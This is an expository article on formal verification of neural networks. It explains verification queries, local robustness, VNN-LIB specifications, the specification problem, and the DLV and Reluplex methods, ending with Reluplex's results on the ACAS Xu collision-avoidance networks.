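# Formal verification of neural networks: what has been proved, how, and why proofs are rarer than attacks

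## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The practice comes from hardware and software engineering, where engineers have long proved that circuits, compilers and operating-system kernels meet written specifications. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes a system that Pulina and Tacchella built in 2010 as the first to do this for neural networks. The system handled networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units.

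Interest in verifying neural networks grew once researchers saw how fragile accurate networks can be. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the label a very accurate network gave an image. This fragility matters most where the network is a component of a larger system, such as the part of a car's software that recognises pedestrians.

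### The network as a fixed function

Once training is over, a neural network is a fixed function f. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list of numbers f(x). A feed-forward network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear step σ to each result. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, writes the whole computation on one line, for a network with L layers:

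x₀ = x,  x_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ x_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ),  f(x) = x_L

In the networks that researchers verify most often, σ is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer often omits it. A classifier has one output for each class, and its prediction is the class with the largest output. Training sets the weights W and biases b, which stay fixed during verification.

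A very small network is enough to show most of what follows:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. It is a fragment of the example with which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, explained their own method, and the same two neurons open the running example of a survey by Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), *When to Trust AI*. The input (0.5, 0.2), for instance, gives ReLU(0.7) + ReLU(0.3) = 1. Consider three claims about the network, each meant to hold for every permitted input:

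- Claim A: y ≤ 3.5
- Claim B: y ≤ 2.5
- Claim C: y ≤ 1.5

### The verification query

All three claims have the same form. Let X be the set of inputs in question and ψ the property, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed. The verification query asks whether

for all x in X: ψ(f(x))

For claim B, X is the square of points with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and ψ(y) is the inequality y ≤ 2.5. The square contains infinitely many points, so no program can go through them one at a time. A verifier turns the question round and looks for an input that breaks the property:

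there is an x in X such that ψ(f(x)) is false

Such an x is a counterexample. The verifier disproves the claim by finding one, or proves it by showing that none exists. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the standard names for these outcomes, which are "satisfiable" when a counterexample exists and "unsatisfiable" when the property holds.

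The reversal is built into VNN-LIB, the field's common language for writing queries. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the meaning of a query as a question about existence: is there an input that makes all the listed assertions true at once? Anyone who wants to prove a claim must therefore write down its opposite. Claim B looks like this, after a line that states the version of the language:

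```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1]  1.0))
(assert (>  Y[0]  2.5))
```

The first four assertions describe the square, and the fifth contradicts claim B. Only the last number changes for claims A and C. The word "real" lets the verifier use exact real numbers, although a computer running the network rounds them. The weights are in a separate file, which can be the same file a finished product runs.

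Claim C is false because at (1, 0) the output is ReLU(1) + ReLU(1) = 2, which exceeds 1.5. Anybody can check this by running the network once. Claims A and B are true, but no number of runs could prove them. Proving them takes an argument that covers the whole square at once. A good approximate method is enough for A, but B needs a more exact one.

This difference between the two answers shapes the rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), explains that the organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must therefore supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it.

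A proof also covers only the inputs in X. The example network returns 6 at (3, 0), but that point is outside the square, so a proof of claim B does not cover it.

### Local robustness

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which requires a classifier to keep its answer when its input changes slightly. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the usual one is the ε-ball in the maximum norm around a given input x₀:

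B(x₀, ε) = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

For an image, this means that each pixel may become lighter or darker by at most ε, independently of the others, so the "ball" is really a box. The square of the example network is the ball of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). Other distance measures are also used, but this one has the practical advantage that a few linear inequalities describe the box completely, and optimisation software handles those well. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) relies on this advantage.

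A classifier f is locally robust at x₀ if

for all x in B(x₀, ε): argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x₀)

where argmax picks out the class with the largest output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang put the correct label on the right-hand side instead, so that a network which misclassifies x₀ itself fails immediately. Either way, this is a verification query with the ball as X and "the class stays the same" as ψ. A counterexample to it is what the machine-learning literature calls an adversarial example.

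### Tests, attacks and average accuracy

A test runs the network on one input and checks the output. Passing ten thousand tests of claim A shows that the claim holds at those ten thousand points of the square, but the tests don't check the points between them. This network is so simple that nothing odd can happen there, but we know that from the formula for y, and using the formula to rule out exceptions is the beginning of a proof.

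Random tests are more likely to miss a false claim when it fails on a smaller share of the input set. Claim C fails on about 14 per cent of the square, so twenty random tests would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. The claim y ≤ 1.99 is also false, since y is 2 at (1, 0), but it fails on only a quarter of one per cent of the square, so a hundred random tests would all pass with a probability of about 78 per cent. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that finding n failing inputs through testing shows only that there are at least n, while a security guarantee requires an upper bound on how many there are.

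Testing every input is impractical, even when the number of inputs is finite. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers in some tens of microseconds, and calculated that checking every possible multiplication would take more than 10,000 years. The number of possible images is far larger. Singh and colleagues point out that if each of the 784 pixels in a standard picture of a handwritten digit could take just two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures to check, or roughly 10²³⁶.

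An attack is a directed search for a single violation. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input pushes the output furthest toward a violation. A successful attack disproves the claim by producing a counterexample, but a failed one shows very little, as the example network illustrates. Suppose an attacker wants to refute claim C and starts from (−0.5, 0). Both sums inside the ReLUs are negative there, so y is 0 and stays 0 under any small change. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow. The same happens throughout a quarter of the square. An attacker who starts at (0.5, 0) instead can follow the gradient straight to the counterexample at (1, 0).

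Attackers know this and try many starting points, and their methods have improved a great deal. But the history of defences suggests that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Tjeng and colleagues recall several defences that looked successful when published but were later defeated by a new kind of attack. Their verifier also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did, on classifiers of handwritten digits and of small colour photographs. For one digit classifier, with ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the verifier showed that 4.38 per cent of test images had an adversarial example within the ball and proved the rest robust. An attack alone could have given only a lower bound on that percentage.

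*SoundnessBench* (2024) shows that a failed attack is not a proof. The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 deliberately planted counterexamples. Each network was trained to give wrong answers at the planted points and robust, correct answers almost everywhere else, so that attacks would miss the planted points. The attacks fail even though the property being tested is false. Because ordinary training does not aim to hide counterexamples, the benchmark is not evidence of how often hidden ones occur in practice.

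Average accuracy, the figure most often quoted for a classifier, is the share of a fixed set of examples that the network labels correctly. It does not measure how the network behaves on the points around those examples. Statistical learning theory bounds how often a network will err on new inputs, provided they come from the same source as the training data. Goodfellow and Papernot note that engineers seldom use these bounds because they are so conservative. The larger problem for security is that the bounds don't cover inputs that an attacker chooses precisely because they are unusual.

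### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can go wrong by proving too much or by settling too little. Write V(f, X, ψ) for the verifier's answer to a query. The verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved:

if V(f, X, ψ) = "proved", then ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X

It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query one way or the other:

for every f, X and ψ that it accepts: V(f, X, ψ) is "proved" or a valid counterexample

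Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but useless. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete prove many true properties and answer "unknown" to the rest, usually because they reason about a somewhat larger set of outputs than the network can produce. Under a time limit, a complete verifier also leaves some queries unanswered, as Tjeng and colleagues observe, but its user can always get more answers by allowing more time.

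Researchers treat a wrong answer as much worse than no answer. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, but deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The heavy penalty is reasonable because users cannot easily tell when a proof is false. A program that implements a sound method can still be unsound. *SoundnessBench* used planted counterexamples to find bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

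### Why ordinary program verification does not carry over

Dijkstra concluded from his multiplier example that we can only sample a mechanism's behaviour if we treat it as a black box, so a convincing demonstration of correctness has to examine its internal structure. He argued that programmers should therefore write programs whose structure makes such a demonstration possible. In one of his examples, two lines of code halve a number dd and then subtract it from another number r if the halved dd is no larger than r. He proved that if 0 ≤ r < dd held before the two lines, it holds after them. The programmer's intention supplied the relation to prove, and the proof is short because the code has only two cases.

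A neural network's weights can be read, so it is not a black box in Dijkstra's sense. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) stresses that a network, like a program, follows a precise sequence of instructions and is in principle open to the same kind of proof. But a network has no line of code that shows what it is intended to do. Bollig gives two networks, each with two inputs and three ReLU neurons arranged in the same way. The weights of the first are all 0, 1 or −1, and a little algebra shows that it computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), each close to the larger input.

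The second network may also be meant to return the larger input, at least roughly, but at (−3, −2) it returns 0.07 instead of −2. It may still be adequate if its makers needed approximate answers only for positive inputs, but it is badly wrong if they needed them for all inputs. We can't tell from the weights which they needed, so someone has to specify the property separately. That is easy for a maximum and much harder for "this picture shows a dog".

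## Which properties can be written down

Bollig remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network to recognise one. Each of the 3,618 queries in VNN-COMP 2026 nevertheless came with a formal property. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe show which properties people have managed to write down, and how close these come to what the users of a network want.

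### Five kinds of property

The most familiar property is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input in the ball B(x₀, ε). One local robustness benchmark has three networks that sort German road signs into 43 classes. For each network, it uses three randomly chosen test pictures and balls of five sizes around each picture, for a total of 45 queries.

Rules for controllers fix what the output may be when the inputs lie in certain ranges. The engineers behind ACAS Xu, a set of networks that issue turn advice to aircraft, wrote several. One rule forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The smallest output determines the advice, so the rule becomes

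for all x in R: f_clear(x) > minⱼ fⱼ(x)

where R is the box of distances, angles and speeds that describes the situation.

Monotonicity means that a larger input never produces a smaller output:

for all x, x′ in X: if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The NN4Sys benchmark requires that networks estimating how many records a database query will return never lower their estimate when the query is widened, because widening a query cannot reduce the number of matches. The aerospace company Collins requires a local version of this property for networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft part.

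NN4Sys also contains bounds on prediction error. A learned index is a network that predicts where in a sorted table a record sits. The true position p(x) is known for every key x, so the requirement is

for all x in X: |f(x) − p(x)| ≤ e

and a database that can rely on it needs to search only a short stretch of the table. In practice the proposers list intervals of inputs and pair each with the interval in which the output must fall.

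The last kind deals with changes that a ball of pixels describes badly. Slanting a handwritten digit, for instance, alters some pixels completely and leaves others alone. The team behind the verifier Marabou used a generative model g, a network that takes a digit x₀ and a list of numbers z describing the slant, and returns the slanted picture. They attached a digit classifier f to it and required

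for all z in B(z₀, ε): argmaxᵢ fᵢ(g(x₀, z)) = c

where z₀ stands for a typical slant and c is the correct digit. For the verifier, g and f together are just one longer network.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Checking monotonicity means comparing two runs of the same network. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express this comparison because it assumed one network with one input and one output. Researchers worked around this by merging copies of a network into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one deployed, and that merging prevents a verifier from reusing bounds computed for one copy on the other.

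Version 2.0 makes the merging unnecessary. The query below tests whether the output of the small example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), can decrease when its first input increases. It omits the version line and the bounds that keep both points in the square.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
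  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (>  Y[0] V[0]))
```

The line with "equal-to" declares that g is the same network as f. This query has no solution, because neither ReLU's output can decrease when x₁ increases. If the two inputs exchange roles, the query has a solution, because the network's output falls from 1 at (0, −1) to 0 at (0, 0).

A looser declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can now also have several inputs and outputs (such as a photograph and its metadata), refer to values in hidden layers, and state whether numbers are 32-bit floating-point or exact reals. Version 1.0 had no written grammar or formally defined meaning, and verifiers accepted incompatible dialects of it. Version 2.0 has both, and Roy and colleagues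 checked its internal consistency in the proof assistant Agda. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions, and four further benchmarks, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, came only in version 2.0.

Formulas can still only add, subtract, multiply and compare. They cannot contain the sines and cosines needed to express the physical constraints of an electric power grid. One power-grid benchmark therefore includes the constraint calculation in the network file, so that the query only has to bound the result. Workarounds like this let the language express many more properties, but only when somebody knows the formula.

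### The specification argument

For many tasks nobody does. The resulting argument about verification has a simple structure:

1. A proof needs a formal property.
2. "Recognise a stop sign" has no formal definition in terms of pixels.
3. So a proof about a network that recognises stop signs has to be a proof of something else, such as robustness in small balls around labelled pictures.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry considered a module in a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They thought that writing a specification for it was hard and perhaps impossible. The problem of specification became more pressing a year later, when Goodfellow and Papernot argued that the weakness of the known defences against adversarial examples pointed to a lack of verification. It was still unsolved in 2025, when Cordeiro and colleagues wrote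 that a specification should cover the inputs a network will meet in operation, but that in most cases nobody can define that set precisely. The common practice is to approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

That a proof needs a formal property is true by definition, but the property need not state the right answer. Bollig's example is a network that decides on loans. Let K be the set of features that may legitimately matter, which leaves out gender and ethnicity. Fairness then requires

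for all x, x′ in X: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i in K, then argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x) = argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x′)

One can write this property down without defining creditworthiness. Similarly, one can require a small network to choose the same class as a large one on every input in some set, to justify replacing the large one. Such properties only compare outputs with each other and don't specify which are correct, so a small network that meets this requirement makes the same mistakes as the large one on those inputs.

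The claim that stop signs have no definition over pixels is harder to assess. A network can be useful even when we can define a correct output, despite Bollig's remark that with a definition we would hardly need the network. The power-grid networks, for example, predict solutions to an optimisation problem whose constraints engineers can write out in full. They save the work of solving the problem, and checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. For stop signs, we don't even have a condition to check.

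One way around this is to define pictures by how they are generated. In the benchmark cGAN, a trained generator takes a distance d and four numbers describing the surroundings, and returns a camera picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network must recover the distance from the picture. "A picture of a vehicle ten metres ahead" is then formally defined as any picture the generator returns for d = 10. But the generator is itself learned, and no proof about the combined network can establish that the generator's pictures resemble real camera pictures.

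The benchmark MetaRoom computes pictures from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room instead of using a learned generator. It covers very small camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and gives the verifier only the range of values each pixel takes during the movement. Those ranges also allow pictures that no camera position would produce. So I would keep a weaker form of the premise, that nobody has defined a stop sign without using another learned component, a scan or a sample of pictures.

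### Where the substitutes go wrong

A classifier that answers "stop sign" for every input is useless, but it is perfectly robust around every picture and for every ε because its answer never changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition also requires the label to be correct, so this classifier fails it on every picture of anything else. Certified accuracy has the same requirement, since it is the share of test inputs for which a network provably gives the correct label throughout the ball. With ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would score 10 per cent.

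This classifier also shows why we shouldn't require robustness everywhere. Suppose a network gave the same answer for any two pictures within some fixed distance ε of each other. We can turn any picture into any other by fading between them in steps smaller than ε. The answer can't change at any step, so the network would give every picture the same answer and be useless as a classifier. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a milder requirement, confidence-based robustness, which allows changes close to the boundary between classes. The more common solution is to require robustness only around selected pictures, but the usefulness of that requirement depends heavily on which pictures are selected and how they are labelled.

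A valid proof can certify an error if the label is wrong. Suppose someone has labelled a picture of a stop sign "yield" and the network also classifies it as "yield". A verifier may then prove that the network outputs "yield" for all of the infinitely many pictures in the ball. If the network correctly outputs "stop", the verifier reports a violation instead.

With text, the region that a verifier examines can be even further from what people care about. Every point near a photograph is still a picture, though perhaps a noisy one, but there is no continuous range of sentences between one sentence and another. The benchmark safeNLP supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 queries in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. It has two small classifiers, one for users who ask whether they are talking to a machine and one for medical questions. To build a query, its proposers took a sentence that the classifier should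 accept and generated variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by rephrasing the whole sentence. They converted each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 30) that a language model computes from the sentence. The query asks whether the classifier accepts every point in a box drawn around these embeddings.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, report that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. The other points don't weaken a proof, which still covers the valid sentences in the region, but they can make a counterexample impossible to interpret. The bigger problem is that a new phrasing of the question may fall outside every verified region, where no proof covers it. Larger regions would include more phrasings but are harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes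 fitted to the variants include more phrasings than balls do and are easier to verify.

A box can also contain a sentence that does not belong there. The researchers had the language model Vicuna rephrase a message from someone who wants to chat to a human and asks whether the chatbot is one. Vicuna returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the box contains that sentence, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

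### Replies to the argument

Partial properties are still useful. If a network labels a picture of a stop sign correctly, but a change no one can see makes it answer "speed limit", the network has made a mistake under any sensible definition of a stop sign. Robustness around such a picture, for a small enough ε, is therefore necessary for recognising the sign, though far from sufficient. A counterexample reveals a real fault, and a proof rules out such faults near that picture.

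Partial properties can also be graded. In *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) group stop and yield signs together as critical signs. Suppose a verifier cannot rule out that a network mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, but can rule out every answer outside the group. An ordinary robustness query would return "unknown" or "not robust". Their method reports that the answer stays within the group, and a designer could use this to make the vehicle slow down and stop at either sign. The difference between stopping and yielding may still matter a lot to a driver behind at a junction, and Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli acknowledge that the grouping depends on the analyst's judgement.

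The argument is much weaker for control tasks, where written rules often exist. An engineer can say what a collision-avoidance system must not advise without defining anything over pixels. These rules are usually partial too. The ACAS Xu rule above excludes one piece of advice in one situation and doesn't specify which of the others is best. But the rules come from people who know the task, and they cover whole ranges of situations rather than only inputs near a few examples.

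Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole system rather than giving the learned component an exact specification. It is easy to state, without mentioning neural networks, that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object. This seems to me the right place to start for a safety requirement, since passengers and pedestrians care about distance. But the difficulty of specifying the network remains. A car that finds objects with a camera keeps its distance only if the network processing the images detects them, so a proof about the car needs a written assumption about that network.

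## Exact proof by case analysis: Huang et al. and Katz et al.

A verifier has to prove that a property holds for infinitely many inputs using a finite argument. At the same conference in 2017, two groups presented ways to do this for networks far larger than earlier verifiers could handle. Both replace the infinite set of inputs with a finite list of cases. Huang et al., at Oxford, check individual points and rely on assumptions about what happens between them. Katz et al., at Stanford, divide the inputs into regions where the network is a linear function and reason about each region as a whole.

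### Searching a region point by point

The Oxford method, which Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, developed for image classifiers, starts from a picture x. The user chooses a region η around x in which every picture should look the same to a person, and a set Δ of manipulations. A manipulation is a small step, such as making some of the pixels slightly lighter or darker. The network counts as safe at x if no sequence of these steps changes the class while staying inside η. The search goes like this:

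1. Start at x and apply every manipulation in Δ.
2. Apply every manipulation again to each result, and stop along any path when the next step would leave η.
3. Run the network at each point reached and compare its class with the class of x.
4. Report a counterexample if a class differs. Otherwise, report that the network is safe in this layer and repeat the search in the next one.

Huang and colleagues use manipulations that raise, lower or leave unchanged each of d chosen values, which gives 3^d − 1 possible steps from any point. With two values there are eight steps, so x and the eight points around it form a three-by-three grid.

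Huang and colleagues proved that a grid search that finds no change of class proves the whole region η safe, provided three conditions hold. The search must try every manipulation at every point it reaches, and the boxes spanned by the steps must cover η completely. Each manipulation must also be minimal, meaning that no point on the way has a class different from the classes at both ends. Otherwise, the class could change and change back between two grid points. They also say that computing minimal manipulations is not practical.

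Checking only a grid of points is reasonable for digital pictures, because the brightness of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255 and steps of one level skip nothing that a camera could record. But even if each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit can change by at most one level, there are about 10³⁷⁴ pictures to check.

### Moving the search into the hidden layers

Huang and colleagues therefore work through the network layer by layer. For the first hidden layer, their tool computes a region that covers everything the input region can produce there. It then looks for steps fine enough that a chain of them reproduces each step taken in the input layer. Huang and colleagues proved that, with such steps, safety in one layer implies safety in the layer before it, so each deeper layer provides a finer check of the same claim. They chose to work in hidden layers partly because deep networks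 are thought to transform images gradually until the classes are easy to separate.

A small experiment by Huang et al. shows why the finer check matters. They trained a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons to tell points above a curve from points below it. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), they took a region reaching one unit in each direction and searched it in steps of one unit. All nine grid points had the same class, but the region contained points of both classes, so checking only the input layer would have meant accepting a false claim. They found a counterexample by searching the first hidden layer, over two of its 20 neurons.

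The tool, called DLV, does much of this work using Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver takes a formula that combines statements with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether any values make the formula true. The statements may be inequalities between real numbers. DLV uses Z3 to choose regions and step sizes, to search within a layer, and to find an input picture that produces a given set of hidden values.

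To run on real classifiers, DLV takes several shortcuts. It matches the steps of neighbouring layers only approximately, because exact matching made the steps too small. It changes only some of the values in a layer, preferring those furthest from the layer's average. It also divides these values into small groups, called features, which it assumes are independent. In the experiment on handwritten digits, DLV could change up to 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer, in groups of five. If each value can go up, go down or stay the same, there are about 10⁷¹ combinations of 150 values, but only 243 for each of the 30 groups. Because this saving relies on the groups being independent, the search can miss a change of class that needs an unusual combination of groups.

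### What DLV found

These shortcuts let DLV run on networks that no other verifier of the time could handle. The digit classifier had 600,810 parameters. For most pictures, DLV found an input that the network classified differently within 100 changes to the first hidden layer, which took up to several minutes. When limited to 40 changes, it sometimes got through every layer without finding such an input and reported the picture safe. On a 1.25-million-parameter classifier of small colour photographs, finding a counterexample took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. On a classifier of German road signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to find an altered stop sign that the network classified as a speed limit of 30.

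The largest network tested was VGG16, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 138 million parameters. DLV changed 6,346 values in the network's second layer and got a street sign classified as a bird house. It reported another street sign safe after searching changes to 20,000 of the layer's 3.2 million values, less than 1 per cent. This result is much weaker than a proof of local robustness in a ball around the picture.

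Most of these results are counterexamples, and DLV performed about as well as the attacks of its day. When it could change 450 values, it found a misclassification for 98 per cent of 500 digit images. Two gradient-based attacks reached 97.2 and 99 per cent, and the more successful one also needed smaller changes on average. Huang and colleagues describe the verification needed for a "safe" verdict as "exponential in the number of features" and say it requires too much computation to be practical for larger images.

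Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at Stanford raised a different objection in *Reluplex*. A "safe" verdict from a grid holds only if the finite set of points represents the infinite region correctly. Huang and colleagues answered that Reluplex encodes the whole network at once and had been demonstrated on 300 ReLU neurons, while their own digit classifier had 630,016. Both criticisms were fair. DLV could run on large networks but needed assumptions that nobody could check in practice, and Reluplex, which needed no such assumptions, could handle only small networks.

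### Four cases that settle the example

Reluplex uses the fact that a ReLU is linear on each side of zero. A neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative. Once we know which neurons are active (the activation pattern), the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

The example network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has two neurons and therefore four patterns. The two diagonals of the square cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern:

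| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Largest y in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2·x₁ | 2, for example at (1, 0) |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest values follow from both coordinates lying between −1 and 1. Since the four triangles cover the square, y never exceeds 2, which proves claim A (y ≤ 3.5) and claim B (y ≤ 2.5). Each row covers every point of its triangle, so the argument leaves no gaps, unlike a search over a grid.

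The trouble is that each additional neuron can double the number of rows in the table, because it can be active or inactive with every pattern of the others, so n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. A network with n inputs and one neuron ReLU(xᵢ) per input has all 2ⁿ patterns if every input can take both signs. For 300 neurons, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Many of the combinations are often impossible. Three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so three neurons in one layer with two inputs have at most seven patterns instead of eight. Similar counting gives an upper limit of about 10³⁸ patterns for a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, which is still far too many for a program to check one at a time.

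Katz and colleagues mention an earlier method that avoided the problem by choosing a region so small that no neuron changes state in it. The question then becomes a single linear problem, but the answer doesn't apply to larger regions, where neurons do change state.

### Repair first, split later

Reluplex takes its name from "ReLU with simplex". The simplex method is a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, or showing that none exist. It starts from values that satisfy the equations but may lie outside their permitted ranges. It corrects one variable at a time, adjusting others so the equations stay true. Eventually either every variable is within its range, or some variable is out of range and no allowed adjustment can bring it closer, which proves that no solution exists.

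Simplex can't handle a ReLU directly, so Katz and colleagues represent each neuron by two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and a for the value after it. Reluplex temporarily allows violations of a = max(0, b), just as simplex temporarily allows variables outside their ranges, and fixes each violation later by changing either a or b.

In the example network, b₁ = x₁ + x₂, b₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = a₁ + a₂. Suppose we want to refute claim C (y ≤ 1.5), and look for an input with y of at least 1.6. One possible run is:

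1. Every variable starts at 0. The equations hold, but y is too small.
2. Raise y to 1.6, which forces a₁ up to 1.6. The first neuron now breaks the ReLU rule, because b₁ is still 0.
3. Raise b₁ to 1.6 to repair it. Since b₁ = x₁ + x₂, this pushes x₁ to 1.6, beyond its limit.
4. Lower x₁ to 1 and raise x₂ to 0.6, which keeps their sum at 1.6. Now b₂ is 0.4 while a₂ is 0, so the second neuron breaks the rule.
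5. Raise a₂ to 0.4. This raises y to 2, which is permitted, and nothing is left to repair.

The run ends at the input (1, 0.6), where the network does return 2, so Reluplex has found a counterexample without considering any activation patterns. Katz et al. make the same observation about their own small example.

Proving that no counterexample exists usually requires splitting the problem into cases, since repairs could otherwise go on for ever. Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron. When the count reaches five, a threshold the researchers chose by experiment, it splits the problem into one case where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. For claim B, it has to rule out every y above 2.5. Suppose it splits on the first neuron. In the inactive case, y equals a₂, which cannot exceed 2 because x₁ − x₂ cannot, so Reluplex doesn't need to split on the second neuron. In the active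 case it does, and y is then either 2·x₁ or x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the proof is complete after three cases instead of four.

This kind of saving decides whether the method is usable on a large network. Reluplex keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable and tightens them as it runs. If the bounds show that b must be positive, the neuron is active, and if they show that b must be negative, it is inactive. In either case the neuron needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it also works out which split caused it. If it has made eight splits and the fifth is the cause, it can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

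Katz and colleagues proved that the procedure is sound and complete if the arithmetic is exact, but their program used rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so the worst case remains very slow unless P = NP.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks approximate the table in less than three megabytes.

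Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. Six hidden layers contain 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the lowest score determines the advice. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one 3 degrees. Two other quantities determine which network applies: the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine possible values).

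Verifying even networks this small was a large step forward, since earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The networks also suit verification well because their five inputs have physical meanings that make rules easy to write. Previous certification work had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, some for nearly all the networks and some for a single one. The times below are totals over all networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

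| | Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
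| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | no answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
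| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

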